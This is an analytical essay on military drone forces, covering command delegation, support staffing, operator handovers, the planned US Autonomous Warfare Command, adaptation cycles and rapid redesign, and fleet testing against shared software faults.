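The opposite danger is that senior officers stop delegating. A general can use the same links that commanders use to direct a fleet to watch a single drone. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), P. W. Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching live video from a Predator drone, ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. Removing a layer of supervisors makes this kind of intervention easier.

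The general could not spend those two hours on the rest of the command. A senior officer who watches a supply drone circle a village sees only what the camera shows, and may not know that the operator is waiting for people to clear a landing place. In the longer term, subordinates who expect to be overruled learn to wait for instructions, and will keep waiting when jamming cuts the link.

A general is sometimes right to step in, for example when a ceasefire begins in ten minutes and the operator hasn't heard. President Trump's June order on military AI holds senior officers accountable too, so they have reason to watch closely, and it would be odd to forbid it. A reasonable compromise is to let them view any drone's camera feed but have the software accept orders only from that drone's current operator. The general then has to go through the chain of command, which leaves a record and gives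 the operator a chance to object.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for replacing the large military staff, a model about 200 years old, with smaller staffs that use AI to combine intelligence and recommend actions. The case rests partly on speed and partly on survival. China's strategy is to disrupt American decision networks with cyber attacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, and small staffs spread across a force would be harder to knock out than a large central one. But smaller headquarters could also make things worse, because a distant general could use the same software that lets a brigade replan its own day in minutes to change the brigade's plans.

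### The jobs that remain

Automating the flying would still leave most of a drone unit's other work to be done. RUSI says each operator depends on drivers and on specialists in communications, electronic warfare, engineering and bomb assembly, and warns that figures for the size of drone forces are therefore misleading. It reports that the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, probably less than half a percent of the force, and that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are often estimated at under 5% of the country's forces.

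| Job | What people do | What adds to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set tasks, limits and priorities, and decide what happens if links fail | Different missions at once |
| Intelligence | Work out what pictures and reports mean | Number of findings |
| Maintenance | Inspect, repair and update machines | Flying hours and breakdowns |
| Launch and charging | Load, launch, recover and recharge | Number of flights |
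| Spectrum management | Assign frequencies, and warn crews before their own side jams | Radios and jammers nearby |
| Airspace management | Keep drones clear of helicopters, artillery fire and other units' drones | Units sharing the same air |

None of this work shrinks much when one operator controls 100 drones instead of 10. If each of 100 search drones sends one picture a minute, analysts receive 6,000 an hour. At five seconds a picture, each hour of flight produces more than eight hours of viewing, so the unit needs at least nine analysts, or software that filters out some pictures before anyone sees them.

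Maintaining drones can easily take more people than controlling them. Suppose each of the 1,000 supply drones flies four hours a day and needs a two-hour repair after every 50 flight hours. That makes 80 repairs a day, or 160 hours of work, enough for 20 mechanics on eight-hour shifts. Doubling the time between repairs would free 10 mechanics, which equals the number of operators per shift in the flatter hierarchy.

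*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units in Ukraine often have only 50 to 60% of their authorised personnel, and some as few as 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres, or roughly one person every 400 to 800 metres. Drones, ground robots, sensors and minefields cover much of the ground between them. This is strong evidence that machines can reduce the number of people in trenches, but much weaker evidence that they reduce the size of an army, because a robot that replaces a rifleman still needs a mechanic and someone to bring batteries.

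### Handing over

Long missions outlast any one operator's shift. The next operator can read the drones' positions and battery levels from the screen, but may not find out why one group is waiting, or that the last operator promised another unit a delivery at nine. A good handover includes this information. Changing operators one at a time also helps, because some of the team then always know the full situation.

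In an aircrew, only one pilot flies at any moment, and control passes only when the other pilot says "I have control". Software can enforce the same rule by leaving a group with the outgoing operator until the new one accepts it. Without such a rule, both operators may give orders, or each may think the other is in charge. The two commanders who shared a swarm at Fort Campbell had a mild version of this problem near their boundary.

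Drones wait less for help when a team of operators shares a fleet, but sharing means handing drones over between operators all day. Suppose four operators each look after their own drones. The drones call for help at random times, and the calls vary in length, average 40 seconds, and keep each operator busy 60% of the time. By standard queueing theory, a drone then waits 60 seconds on average. If any free operator can take any call, the average wait falls to about 7 seconds.

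When operators share drones, an operator who has not handled a particular drone before needs time to catch up on it. If this adds 10 seconds to each call, the average wait is about 25 seconds, still much shorter than when operators keep to their own drones. If it adds 20 seconds, the wait rises to nearly two minutes, about twice as long as with separate operators. The value of sharing therefore depends heavily on how well the display brings a new operator up to date.

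### Separate drone forces or drones in every unit

Armies face a similar choice about whether to pool the drones themselves. Suppose each of ten infantry companies needs two scout drones at a time on average, but the number varies randomly. To have enough drones 98% of the time, each company must own five, for a total of 50. If the companies' needs vary independently, a shared unit with 30 drones could serve all ten equally well. But a company with its own drone can have it in the air within minutes, while a request to another unit may take half an hour. In a large battle, all ten companies may also need their drones at once, and the shared unit would then not have enough.

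This suggests keeping small, short-range drones in the units that use them every day and pooling the scarcer long-range ones. Ukraine does something similar. It has a separate drone branch, but ordinary brigades fly drones too. Photographs from two mechanised brigades, published with Livingstone's report, show soldiers controlling an FPV drone that carries food to comrades near Kostiantynivka, and others testing ground robots in the Zaporizhzhia region.

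Britain is at an earlier stage. RUSI says Britain is reluctant to buy drones that may soon be obsolete, which leaves soldiers without real machines to practise on. A new body, Task Force RAID, will look at autonomous systems, among other problems.

In the United States, each service has traditionally developed its own uncrewed systems for its own missions. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) quotes Senate staff who think this work needs central direction. One asked how anyone was supposed to turn the drones bought under Replicator, an earlier Pentagon effort, into usable forces and deliver them to commanders. The staff proposed centralising the preparation of these forces first and handing it back to the services later.

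On 11 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create a combatant command for robots, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, usually across a region such as the Middle East. The services normally recruit, train and equip those forces.

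Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* collected objections to the Senate's proposal. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute argued that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, so they belong at the lowest levels of each service. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expected the proposed command to duplicate others' work. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, thought it would try to expand its mission, as other commands have. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which receives money from weapons contractors, warned that central control would make the machines less responsive to the commanders who need them most.

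Deptula's objection depends on who would direct the drones in battle. The Arms Control Association says that under the Senate draft, the command would handle training, doctrine and interoperability, with "operational employment through other combatant commands". A regional commander would presumably still decide where the drones go, which removes much of the problem. Carr's point is harder to answer, because a central headquarters can set a common radio standard but is badly placed to know which drone a platoon needs in a given week. Kavanagh's worry about duplication applies whoever gives the orders in battle.

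### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command with a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that usually belong to a military service. The obvious precedent is U.S. Special Operations Command, which trains its own forces and buys some of its own equipment.

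A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the way. Owen West, on leave from running DIU, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. On 30 November they sent senior officials a one-page plan, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force, and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
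| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and service-like authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin part of its work |

Vincent notes that a new command of this kind needs Congress to authorise it in law. Without legislation, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are to come from a budget bill that may not pass. Without the law or the money, the Pentagon might end up with a coordinating office that relies on other organisations' existing powers and budgets.

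Ordinary units will keep their drones under the plan, and each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an Army memo also creates a separate Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and calls for drone and robotics specialists in all applicable units. The Army has not announced the new command's leader, location or start date. Army staff also have to work out how autonomous systems fit into at least six existing kinds of unit, including armour, engineers and supply. The Department of Defense (2025) had already ordered the Army to field uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026.

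The United States, like Ukraine, is trying both models at once. This is sensible in principle, but it gives several headquarters an interest in the same drones. A supply battalion that wants different landing gear might have to ask its division, the Army's new command, the Army's new purchasing office or the four-star command, and someone has to decide which.

The command's purchasing powers have drawn the sharpest criticism. Hegseth said the command would have its own budget and acquisition authorities, and suggested testing weapons on the battlefield where feasible. In *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense argues that the command's purpose is to cut out oversight that autonomous weapons badly need. An anonymous former Pentagon official told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially".

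The closest thing to an official reply is an open letter that West and Strasiser published in October. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". West and Strasiser want to move buying decisions and money to front-line troops, and to judge success by how quickly an operational problem leads to a fielded solution that the force can scale up. This addresses the complaint that central buyers are out of touch, since the people who use a drone would have more say in choosing it. It does less to address Murphy's concerns. Troops who need a drone urgently are not well placed to check its software or its price, and judging success by speed gives nobody else a reason to check them.

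## Why manoeuvre depends on rapid redesign

Manoeuvre is movement, combined with fire or the threat of it, to gain an advantage over an opponent. An army manoeuvres when it threatens one bridge so that the defenders leave another open for its main force, whereas a convoy driving from one depot to another is only moving. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, critics who say manoeuvre is dead often confuse it with movement.

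Project Agincourt's emphasis on speed makes sense if the following argument holds:

1. Constant observation and cheap precise weapons punish anyone who moves.
2. A new machine design or a new tactic makes movement possible again.
3. The enemy adapts, and movement becomes dangerous once more.
4. The ability to manoeuvre therefore depends on the adaptation cycle, the loop from a problem met in combat, through a changed design, to the changed machines in use.

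Each step needs testing. In particular, a new design may let drones fly again without letting troops move again.

### Why movement became dangerous

Davis (2025) writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that a satellite-navigation receiver costs 0.13% of what the US Army's portable set cost in 1980, and that the prices of cameras and computing have also fallen steeply. Armies can now afford to watch a front constantly and to attack what they see with drones that cost far less than older guided weapons.

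Davis explains the effect with two theories of combat. Frederick Lanchester, writing around the First World War, calculated that when everyone can aim at everyone else, a force twice as large is four times as strong, because it has twice the fire and each of its members receives half as much. This favours concentration. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes later studied missiles, which arrive in salvos, and found that a weaker but dispersed fleet could win if it fired effectively first. Davis counts drones as salvo weapons, so troops have to approach a position spread out, gather briefly to take it, and spread out again.

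The danger also grows with distance. Chen (2026), in *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies*, describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep along the front in which Ukrainian drones systematically attack Russian forces. Suppose drones have a 5% chance of spotting a supply lorry in each kilometre of a belt that deep. Their chance of spotting it at some point during the crossing is then 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Cutting the risk to 1% per kilometre would reduce this to 26%.

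UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that the drone brigade commander Yurii Fedorenko described the same problem at a forum in Kyiv on 25 September 2026. He called drones the main tactical threat and said troops were particularly vulnerable while moving to their positions or gathered in one place.

Davis, however, doubts that the battlefield will ever be fully "transparent", because bad weather, electronic warfare and deception all hide things. In September 2022 Ukraine surprised Russian forces near Kharkiv and retook some 3,000 square kilometres in six days, which the U.S. Naval Institute article treats as a model of manoeuvre. But drones were scarce then. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 in 2022, whereas in 2025 Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 a month. Kharkiv is therefore weak evidence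 that a similar surprise would work today.

### From radio to fibre-optic cable

The drones have been adapted several times. Most small ones initially used an ordinary radio link to carry the pilot's commands out and the video back. Jammers made that link unreliable. Chen cites an estimate that 60 to 70% of Ukrainian drones fail before reaching their targets because of Russian electronic warfare.

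Crews first tried to keep their radio links working despite jamming. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, describes a cat-and-mouse game over frequencies, in which operators exploit momentary weaknesses. Chen lists analogue video and onboard software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight as two more responses to jamming. An analogue picture gets noisier when jammed, whereas a digital one tends to freeze.

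Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam. Russian units were the first to use them in large numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The figure counts drones in use, not successful flights, and covers only one of Ukraine's forces. Still, crews would be unlikely to accept so many drones that trail a cable if their radio links worked well enough.

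Defences against fibre-optic drones are mostly physical. Both armies put up nets near their bases, which Chen describes as cheap and effective. Russia also searches for Ukrainian drone pilots and uses artillery and glide bombs to push them back, so that their drones cover less of the front. Longer cables can restore some of the lost reach. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that 100-kilometre reels are on sale in Russia. Gosselin-Malo notes that "motherships", larger drones that carry small ones forward, are becoming more common. Radio control also remains in use. Russia has extended its range to 175 kilometres with mesh networks, according to Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026).

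This sequence confirms that the enemy adapts, but the time it takes varies widely. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that both sides develop new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The Hudson Institute writes that designers expect a breakthrough might work only once. Yet the use of fibre-optic drones is still growing more than two years after they appeared in large numbers, even though nets and attacks on their pilots make them less useful.

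The sequence is much weaker evidence that new designs reopen movement. The cable lets drones fly despite jamming, and both sides have it. A lorry driver who used to rely on a jammer is now in more danger, so this new design has probably made manoeuvre harder. A net over the supply road would help that driver more than a better drone. To restore movement, rapid redesign has to include defences against drones as well as drones.

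### A model of the adaptation cycle

A small model shows why the speed of redesign could matter so much. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the enemy needs c weeks to counter a method, and the force then needs r weeks to replace it. The method works for c weeks out of every c + r, so:

Share of time with a working method = c ÷ (c + r)

If the enemy needs eight weeks to counter each new method, a force that needs four weeks to replace it has a working method 67% of the time (8 ÷ 12), compared with 25% (8 ÷ 32) for a force that needs 24 weeks.

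This assumes that engineers wait for the old method to fail before they start on the next. If they start as soon as the old method enters use, and r is no longer than c, the replacement is ready by the time the old method fails. If r is longer than c, the share is c ÷ r.

| Weeks to replace a method | Engineers start when the old one fails | Engineers start when the old one enters use |
|---|---|---|
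| 1 | 89% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |
| 24 | 25% | 33% |
| 260 (five years) | 3% | 3% |

LSE (2026), a paper from the London School of Economics, says a force wins when its innovation cycle is shorter than its adversary's adaptation cycle. This matches the last column, where a force that replaces its methods within eight weeks always has one that works. Starting a redesign early is risky because the engineers have to guess which countermeasure the enemy will choose. At the Kyiv forum, Maria Berlinska, who heads a drone training project, asked for engineering forecasts of Russian developments six months to a year ahead.

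A slow force can also run several projects at once. Three teams that each need 24 weeks and start eight weeks apart together deliver a new method every eight weeks. That costs three times as much as one team, and each team has to anticipate what will be needed 24 weeks ahead.

A force can improve the result by choosing methods that take the enemy longer to counter, as well as by working faster. In the formula, doubling c has the same effect as halving r. A force that needs 24 weeks could halve that to 12, or choose methods that take the enemy 16 weeks to counter, and either change would raise the share from 25% to 40%. The fibre-optic cable is valuable largely because it takes the enemy a long time to counter. Old methods that the enemy has stopped guarding against can also help, because they need little development. The Kyiv Independent describes a revival of chaff, clouds of metal-coated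 glass fibres that aircraft have used to confuse radar since the Second World War.

The model is optimistic because it assumes that the whole fleet changes at once. If a unit converts 1,000 drones at a steady rate over eight weeks, and the enemy starts work on a counter after seeing the first one, on average only half the fleet has the new method while the method still works. The unit would do better to convert most of the fleet before using the method, but it would then learn less from combat before committing itself.

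Movement may also need more than one method to work at the same time. Suppose a supply column needs both scout drones that can fly under jamming and a defence against enemy drones, and each works 67% of the time. If their failures are independent, both work at once only 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67). Commanders would have to wait until both work.

### Adaptation in Contact

*The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt published in March 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. It proposes that the next revolution in military affairs will be "Adaptation in Contact", the deliberate use of the learning cycle as a weapon. In each cycle, engineers use data from contact with the enemy and from technical intelligence to change tactics, software and the configuration of machines. The force then tests the changes and puts them into use before the enemy can react.

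Clark and colleagues distinguish rapid redesign from faster decisions in battle. A clever decision helps one unit once, and an enemy countermeasure can undo it. The redesign loop runs between engagements and changes the whole force. They also think technology gives a smaller lead than it used to, because cloud computing, AI and digital manufacturing are available everywhere. They compare these technologies to 19th-century railways, which every major power had but only Prussia organised its army to exploit.

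The main example is Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea. Teams of operators and engineers used data recorded in each engagement to change the hulls, payloads and autonomy of uncrewed boats. Ukraine kept Russia's fleet out of open water and destroyed ships in defended ports without a "wonder weapon". Ukrainian anti-ship missiles also contributed, sinking the fleet's flagship in April 2022. The conditions were also unusually favourable to rapid redesign, because a navy needs years to replace a warship while its opponent can change a small boat between missions.

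On land the results are less decisive. Clark and colleagues write that a force that adapts faster can "decisively defeat" one with superior firepower. But in *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an episode of the podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark attributed the stalemate in Ukraine partly to Russia learning to adapt too. Ukrainian tactical leaders cited in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* put Russia marginally ahead in tactical adaptation, yet Russia hasn't won decisively either. A small lead in adaptation speed seems more useful for avoiding defeat than for winning.

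Three institutional barriers slow the loop in the United States, according to Clark and colleagues. Those who fight are separate from those who buy equipment, military operations are separate from intelligence, and budgets depend on predictions of what the forces will need rather than what they need now. The resulting delays last weeks for secrecy reviews, months for moving money and years for programme approvals.

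Clark and colleagues want the Pentagon to build "digital rails" that would carry raw combat data to engineers, let them test changes in simulation, and deliver approved updates to the front within hours. Different missions would have their own update loops and share only a few services, so that a submarine programme would not hold back small drones. Clark and colleagues argue that AI would achieve little without these rails, because it would produce ideas faster than the Pentagon could field them.

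They also want to run the loop in peacetime by making calibrated moves and watching how an adversary responds. Clark argued on the podcast that Chinese operations short of war are opportunities to learn, and suggested that American forces could sometimes feint to mislead observers. China can feint too, so peacetime data is probably less reliable than combat data. A probe meant to prevent war could also start one if the other side mistakes it for an attack.

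### Settings, software, parts and airframes

How fast a force can adapt depends on what it has to change. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that engineers at the Russian maker of the Lancet, a one-way attack drone, respond within weeks when operators complain about range or communications. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to use.

| What changes | Documented example | Time | Source |
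|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | An operator marks trees on the map as no-go zones | Within about an hour of preparation | Taranta and colleagues |
| Software | Engineers write and simulate a new landing rule | Two hours | Taranta and colleagues |
| Software | A team installs an update on 50 robots | 5 to 15 minutes | Taranta and colleagues |
| Parts | A maker modifies the Lancet after complaints | Weeks | Ruzic |
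| Airframe | A Western programme fields a whole new system | Five to ten years | Ruzic |

The last row covers approval, contracts and testing as well as the airframe, so it reflects institutional processes more than the difficulty of building a new wing. Small drone designs can change much faster. The Hudson Institute puts their designers' innovation cycles at a month or less.

If the enemy needs eight weeks to counter a method, a software change that takes two days keeps a method working 97% of the time, while a hardware change that takes six weeks keeps one working 57% of the time. But engineers can't always solve the problem with software. If jamming covers every frequency that a drone's radio can use, the drone needs a new radio. A software-defined radio, whose frequencies and signals can be reprogrammed, costs more but can reduce some of those six-week changes to two days. It therefore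 helps to decide early which features the enemy is most likely to attack, and to make those the easiest to change.

The two-hour landing rule is a change the Northrop Grumman team made at Fort Campbell to where drones landed. RISE already had a tactic that landed a drone at the nearest clear spot when its battery ran low, which left drones scattered around the town. The engineers added a map symbol for a recovery point and changed the tactic so that drones flew to that point if the operator had drawn one. More than 70 drones used the changed tactic the same day.

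The engineers could work this fast because the team had already moved tactics into a separate program that uses movements already programmed into the robots. This let them change the landing rule without reprogramming the drones. Previously, tactics had been split between the operator's software and the robots' own code, and writing a new tactic took weeks. The engineers also had a simple simulator that could run more than 100 virtual robots on one computer without an internet connection. It imitated the robots' behaviour without running their real code, so it could miss some faults.

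Quick software changes could not fix every problem in the same exercise. Positioning errors kept ground robots from reliably entering buildings throughout the two-week event. Updating the flight controllers and calibrating their sensors also remained slow. The landing rule was an easy case because the people who wrote it were on site and no enemy was trying to defeat it.

### What speed requires

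Engineers need combat data, including data about failures. A drone that loses its link often sends nothing about what went wrong, and if it crashes behind enemy lines, nobody can recover its records. Engineers who see only the drones that come back will learn mostly from successes. Frequent short status messages help because they at least show where and when each drone went silent. Clark wants secrecy rules to let engineers use signals intelligence quickly, with software removing details that would reveal how it was collected.

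Data is more useful when engineers can talk to the people who collected it. Ruzic describes Ukrainian software developers who work close to combat units and push updates under fire. Ukraine's Brave1 programme connects companies with the armed forces and can get commercial technology into combat within weeks. An engineer on the spot can see, for example, that a supply drone keeps tipping over because crews land it on rubble. A written report might describe the problem only as "landing failure". But an engineer who works with one battalion may solve its problem in a way that doesn't suit the others.

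Open interfaces, which are published standards for how parts or programs connect and exchange data, let a force change one part without redesigning the rest. Suppose a force has six airframe designs and five radio designs and wants every combination to work. If each pair needs its own adapter, engineers have to design 30 adapters. With a common interface, they make each of the 11 designs fit the standard, and a new radio has to fit only that standard instead of needing six new adapters.

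RISE shows this working in software. Outside companies connected the robot-run auctions and the Hive trailer described earlier, as well as a way to search buildings, without rebuilding the rest. But suppliers may resist a standard interface that makes them easier to replace, and a standard that omits something important can become hard to change.

Factories also need spare capacity, because old designs lose value quickly. Suppose a force keeps 12 weeks' supply of a drone and the enemy learns to counter it after eight. A third of the stock is then obsolete before anyone has flown it. It would be better to hold a smaller stock and keep parts and factory time available for the next design. The Australian Army Research Centre says Ukraine went from seven drone companies in 2022 to more than 500 in 2025, when they made 4.5 million FPV drones. With many producers, some can switch to a new design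 while others keep delivering, though partly idle factories still cost money.

Contracts also have to allow the change. Clark said on the podcast that Pentagon officials write budgets about three years before the money becomes available. He welcomed a new arrangement that lets officials who run a group of programmes move money among them without going back to Congress. He also wants buyers to start from a current problem and compare solutions, instead of writing detailed requirements years ahead. A buyer of supply drones, for example, would ask who can deliver 20 kilograms under this month's jamming rather than specify a radio that the enemy may have learned to jam before it arrives.

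Ruzic recommends judging weapons by their cost per result, making more use of contracts exempt from the usual purchasing rules, and working with allies to run controlled trials in combat. A British defence minister has called for cutting procurement from six years to two. In the model, even a two-year (104-week) cycle gives a force a working method 7% of the time if the enemy needs eight weeks to counter each one. Reforms of that size can speed up the purchase of a basic vehicle, but the frequent changes would still have to come after the purchase.

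Faster buying also makes fraud easier. Chen reports that Ukrainian anti-corruption investigators accuse officials of inflating the prices of drones and jammers and taking kickbacks of up to 30% of a contract's value. American purchasing rules are slow partly because they guard against this. One compromise would be to allow quick small purchases but require a full review before a large order. That suits a method the force still has to prove, but the delay before the large order gives the enemy more time to see and copy it.

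### The case for continuity

Some scholars doubt that manoeuvre depends so much on new machines. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the basic pattern of land warfare has changed little since 1917. On this view, attackers struggle against deep, well-prepared defences backed by reserves, but can break through thin ones. Troops who use cover, spread out and combine infantry, armour and artillery well can survive weapons that would destroy less skilled troops.

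Kharkiv fits this account, because the Ukrainians struck a weakly held sector. So does more recent evidence in RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which reports that Ukrainian forces have begun to develop new ways of combining their arms. In Chen's account of this work, a seven-phase method has reduced the share of troops lost in assaults. The method uses new equipment, but much of the improvement seems to come from the order in which troops do things.

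History also suggests that manoeuvre can return without weekly redesign. The U.S. Naval Institute article notes that defenders had the advantage at Gettysburg in 1863, in Manchuria in 1904–05 and on the Western Front from 1914, and armies later regained movement with new tactics and weapons. Those changes took years, and many stayed useful for decades.

Biddle's argument is a good reason to reject the idea that redesign alone restores manoeuvre, but a less convincing reason to redesign slowly. Cover and dispersion are harder to use when a drone can look into a trench from above and follow one person, and a skilled unit loses some of its ability when its scout drones stop working. Manoeuvre probably depends on redesign as well as on trained troops, enough supplies and a weak point in the defence.

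### An opponent who copies

A faster inventor can still lose to an opponent who copies well and produces more. Suppose one side introduces a new supply drone and makes 1,000 a month. Two months later, its opponent has copied the design and starts making 3,000 a month. After one more month, each side has made 3,000, and from then on the copier is ahead. The inventor has three months to gain something that lasts, such as ground or a rebuilt stock of supplies.

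Fibre-optic drones show how easily methods spread. Russia was the first to use them widely, Ukraine copied them on a large scale, and Russian buyers can now get very long cables from a Chinese supplier. Chen reports that Russia has also copied Ukrainian drone tactics. Keeping a method secret helps only until its first use, because the enemy can then collect the wreckage.

Rapid redesign is still valuable when methods can be copied, because copying quickly takes the same data, engineers and factories as inventing. But invention should get only part of the budget, since a force may gain more from producing a proven method in quantity, even if the enemy used it first.

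### The burden of many variants

Frequent changes also make a force harder to supply and train. Suppose a unit needs 16 replacement radios a week on average, with the number varying at random. If all its drones use the same radio, 23 spares are enough in about 95% of weeks. If the drones use four incompatible types and the unit needs four of each on average, it has to hold nine of each, 36 in total, to be about as likely to have enough of every type.

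Training is a bigger difficulty. Chen cites reports that up to 60% of trainees fail some Ukrainian drone courses because of the mental demands, and each new variant requires further learning. Suppose, as in the opening section, that an operator can supervise four supply drones, but only two in the first week after a change. If the enemy needs eight weeks to counter a method and the force then needs four to replace it, each operator supervises an average of 2.5 working drones over the twelve weeks. If the enemy needs only two weeks and the force only one, the method still works 67% of the time, but the average falls to 2 because the first week after a change is now half of the working time.

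Clark accepts that a constantly changing force would be hard to train and supply, so he proposes keeping most units in a common configuration while smaller forces, tailored to a particular region, do most of the adapting. Contractors would run and maintain many of the tailored systems, because they know the equipment and would have to change it often anyway. Operators would learn the basics in ordinary units before serving in a tailored one. This would keep most of the extra spares and retraining out of the main force. However, the tailored units, which would need repairs and changes most often, would depend on civilian staff who may not be able to stay when the fighting gets close.

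## How a changing fleet is tested and secured

A force that changes its drones every few weeks must retest them just as often. Testing drones one at a time misses faults that appear only when many fly together, when some still run old software, or when their operator expects them to behave as they did before the latest change.

### What a test of one machine can miss

Suppose a new rule makes a supply drone climb five metres whenever something comes within ten metres of it. Testers fly one drone towards a mast, and it climbs over. But when two drones with this rule meet at the same height, both climb five metres and are still at the same height.

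Other faults appear only in a partly updated fleet. In the asynchronous auctions described earlier, drones compare timestamps to tell which claim on a task is newer. If the old software counts time in seconds and the new software in milliseconds, every message from an updated drone will look newer than any message from the others. A fleet running only one version would not have this problem. With 50 of 100 drones updated, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs mix the two versions, and with 90 updated, 900 pairs still do.

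Operators can also be unaware of a change in how the drones behave. At Fort Campbell, the Northrop Grumman team's new landing rule sent drones with low batteries to a recovery point instead of the nearest clear spot. An operator who came on shift without hearing about the change might have mistaken this for a fault and ordered the drones to land at once.

### The drone-boat tests of 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats from two makers, Saronic and BlackSea, off California when one boat stalled. Another boat ran into it while officials tried to fix a software glitch, Reuters reported that August. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the moving boat hit a wave, rode over the other's foredeck and appeared to continue on its course. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated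 and capsized the support boat pulling it. The support boat's captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused by software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that made them autonomous. A company that tests only its own product could easily miss this kind of fault. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. After the accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and the pause doesn't prove that its software caused either accident.

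A larger failure had already occurred in May, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats and more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* relays the Journal's account that the idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

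The boats relied on Lattice, control software from the defence company Anduril. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company said it had fixed the software fault before testing resumed. It also said that large exercises are the right place to find such problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

That is a fair defence, since tests are meant to expose faults. But the incident also shows that a response that is safe for one machine may not be safe for a group, because a dozen idle boats obstruct everyone else on the water. Testers therefore need to try both the normal and the fallback behaviour with the whole group.

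### One fault in every machine

The May incident looks like a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many machines because they share software, parts or data. If 100 drones each have a 1% chance of failing on a mission, and the failures are independent, the force loses one drone per mission on average and five or more only about once in 300 missions. The chance of losing all 100 is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

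Now suppose the drones are otherwise perfect but share a fault that has a 1% chance of appearing on any mission. The average loss is still one drone per mission, but the force now loses the whole fleet at once, on average in one mission out of 100. Over 100 missions, it has a 63% chance of this happening at least once.

Most fleets have both independent and shared failures, and shared failures matter more than their probability suggests. A shared fault that appears on only one mission in 10,000 is about 1,300 times as likely as independent failures to stop ten or more drones. Making each drone more reliable does almost nothing to reduce the risk from shared faults.

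Shared faults are also harder to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a drone's own failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 flights without a failure, which 100 drones can provide in three missions. But if a shared fault depends on mission conditions, each mission counts as one test instead of 100, because all the drones meet the same conditions. Testers then need about 300 missions, under conditions as varied as those the fleet will face.

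Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer pictures, which can behave differently once the leaves change colour. If every drone in a unit uses that system, they can all start behaving differently in the same week.

### Mixing designs

The established defence is to use different designs, according to nuclear industry work that Grosvenor and colleagues cite. Suppose a force divides its fleet equally among designs with separate software, and each design has its own 1% chance of a fault that stops all its drones.

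| Designs in the fleet | Chance of losing at least one design | Chance of losing the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 4% | 1 in 100 million |

Mixing designs therefore makes partial failures more common and total failures much rarer, without changing the average loss. This helps a unit that can deliver its most urgent supplies with half of its drones, but hurts a search that needs all of them.

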